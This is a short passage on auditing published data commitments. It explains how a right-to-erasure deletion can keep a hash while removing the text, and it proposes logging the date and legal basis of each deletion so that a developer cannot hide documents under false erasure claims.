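Permanent records can also conflict with privacy. If someone has the right to erasure of their personal data, the developer may have to delete a text that is part of a published commitment. It can delete the text and its random number but keep the hash, so that proofs for all the other items still work. The auditor can then no longer inspect the deleted item or replay any step that used it. A dishonest developer could exploit this by claiming that someone had requested the erasure of documents it wanted to hide. The log should therefore record the date and legal basis of each deletion, and an auditor should compare those dates with the date the audit was announced.
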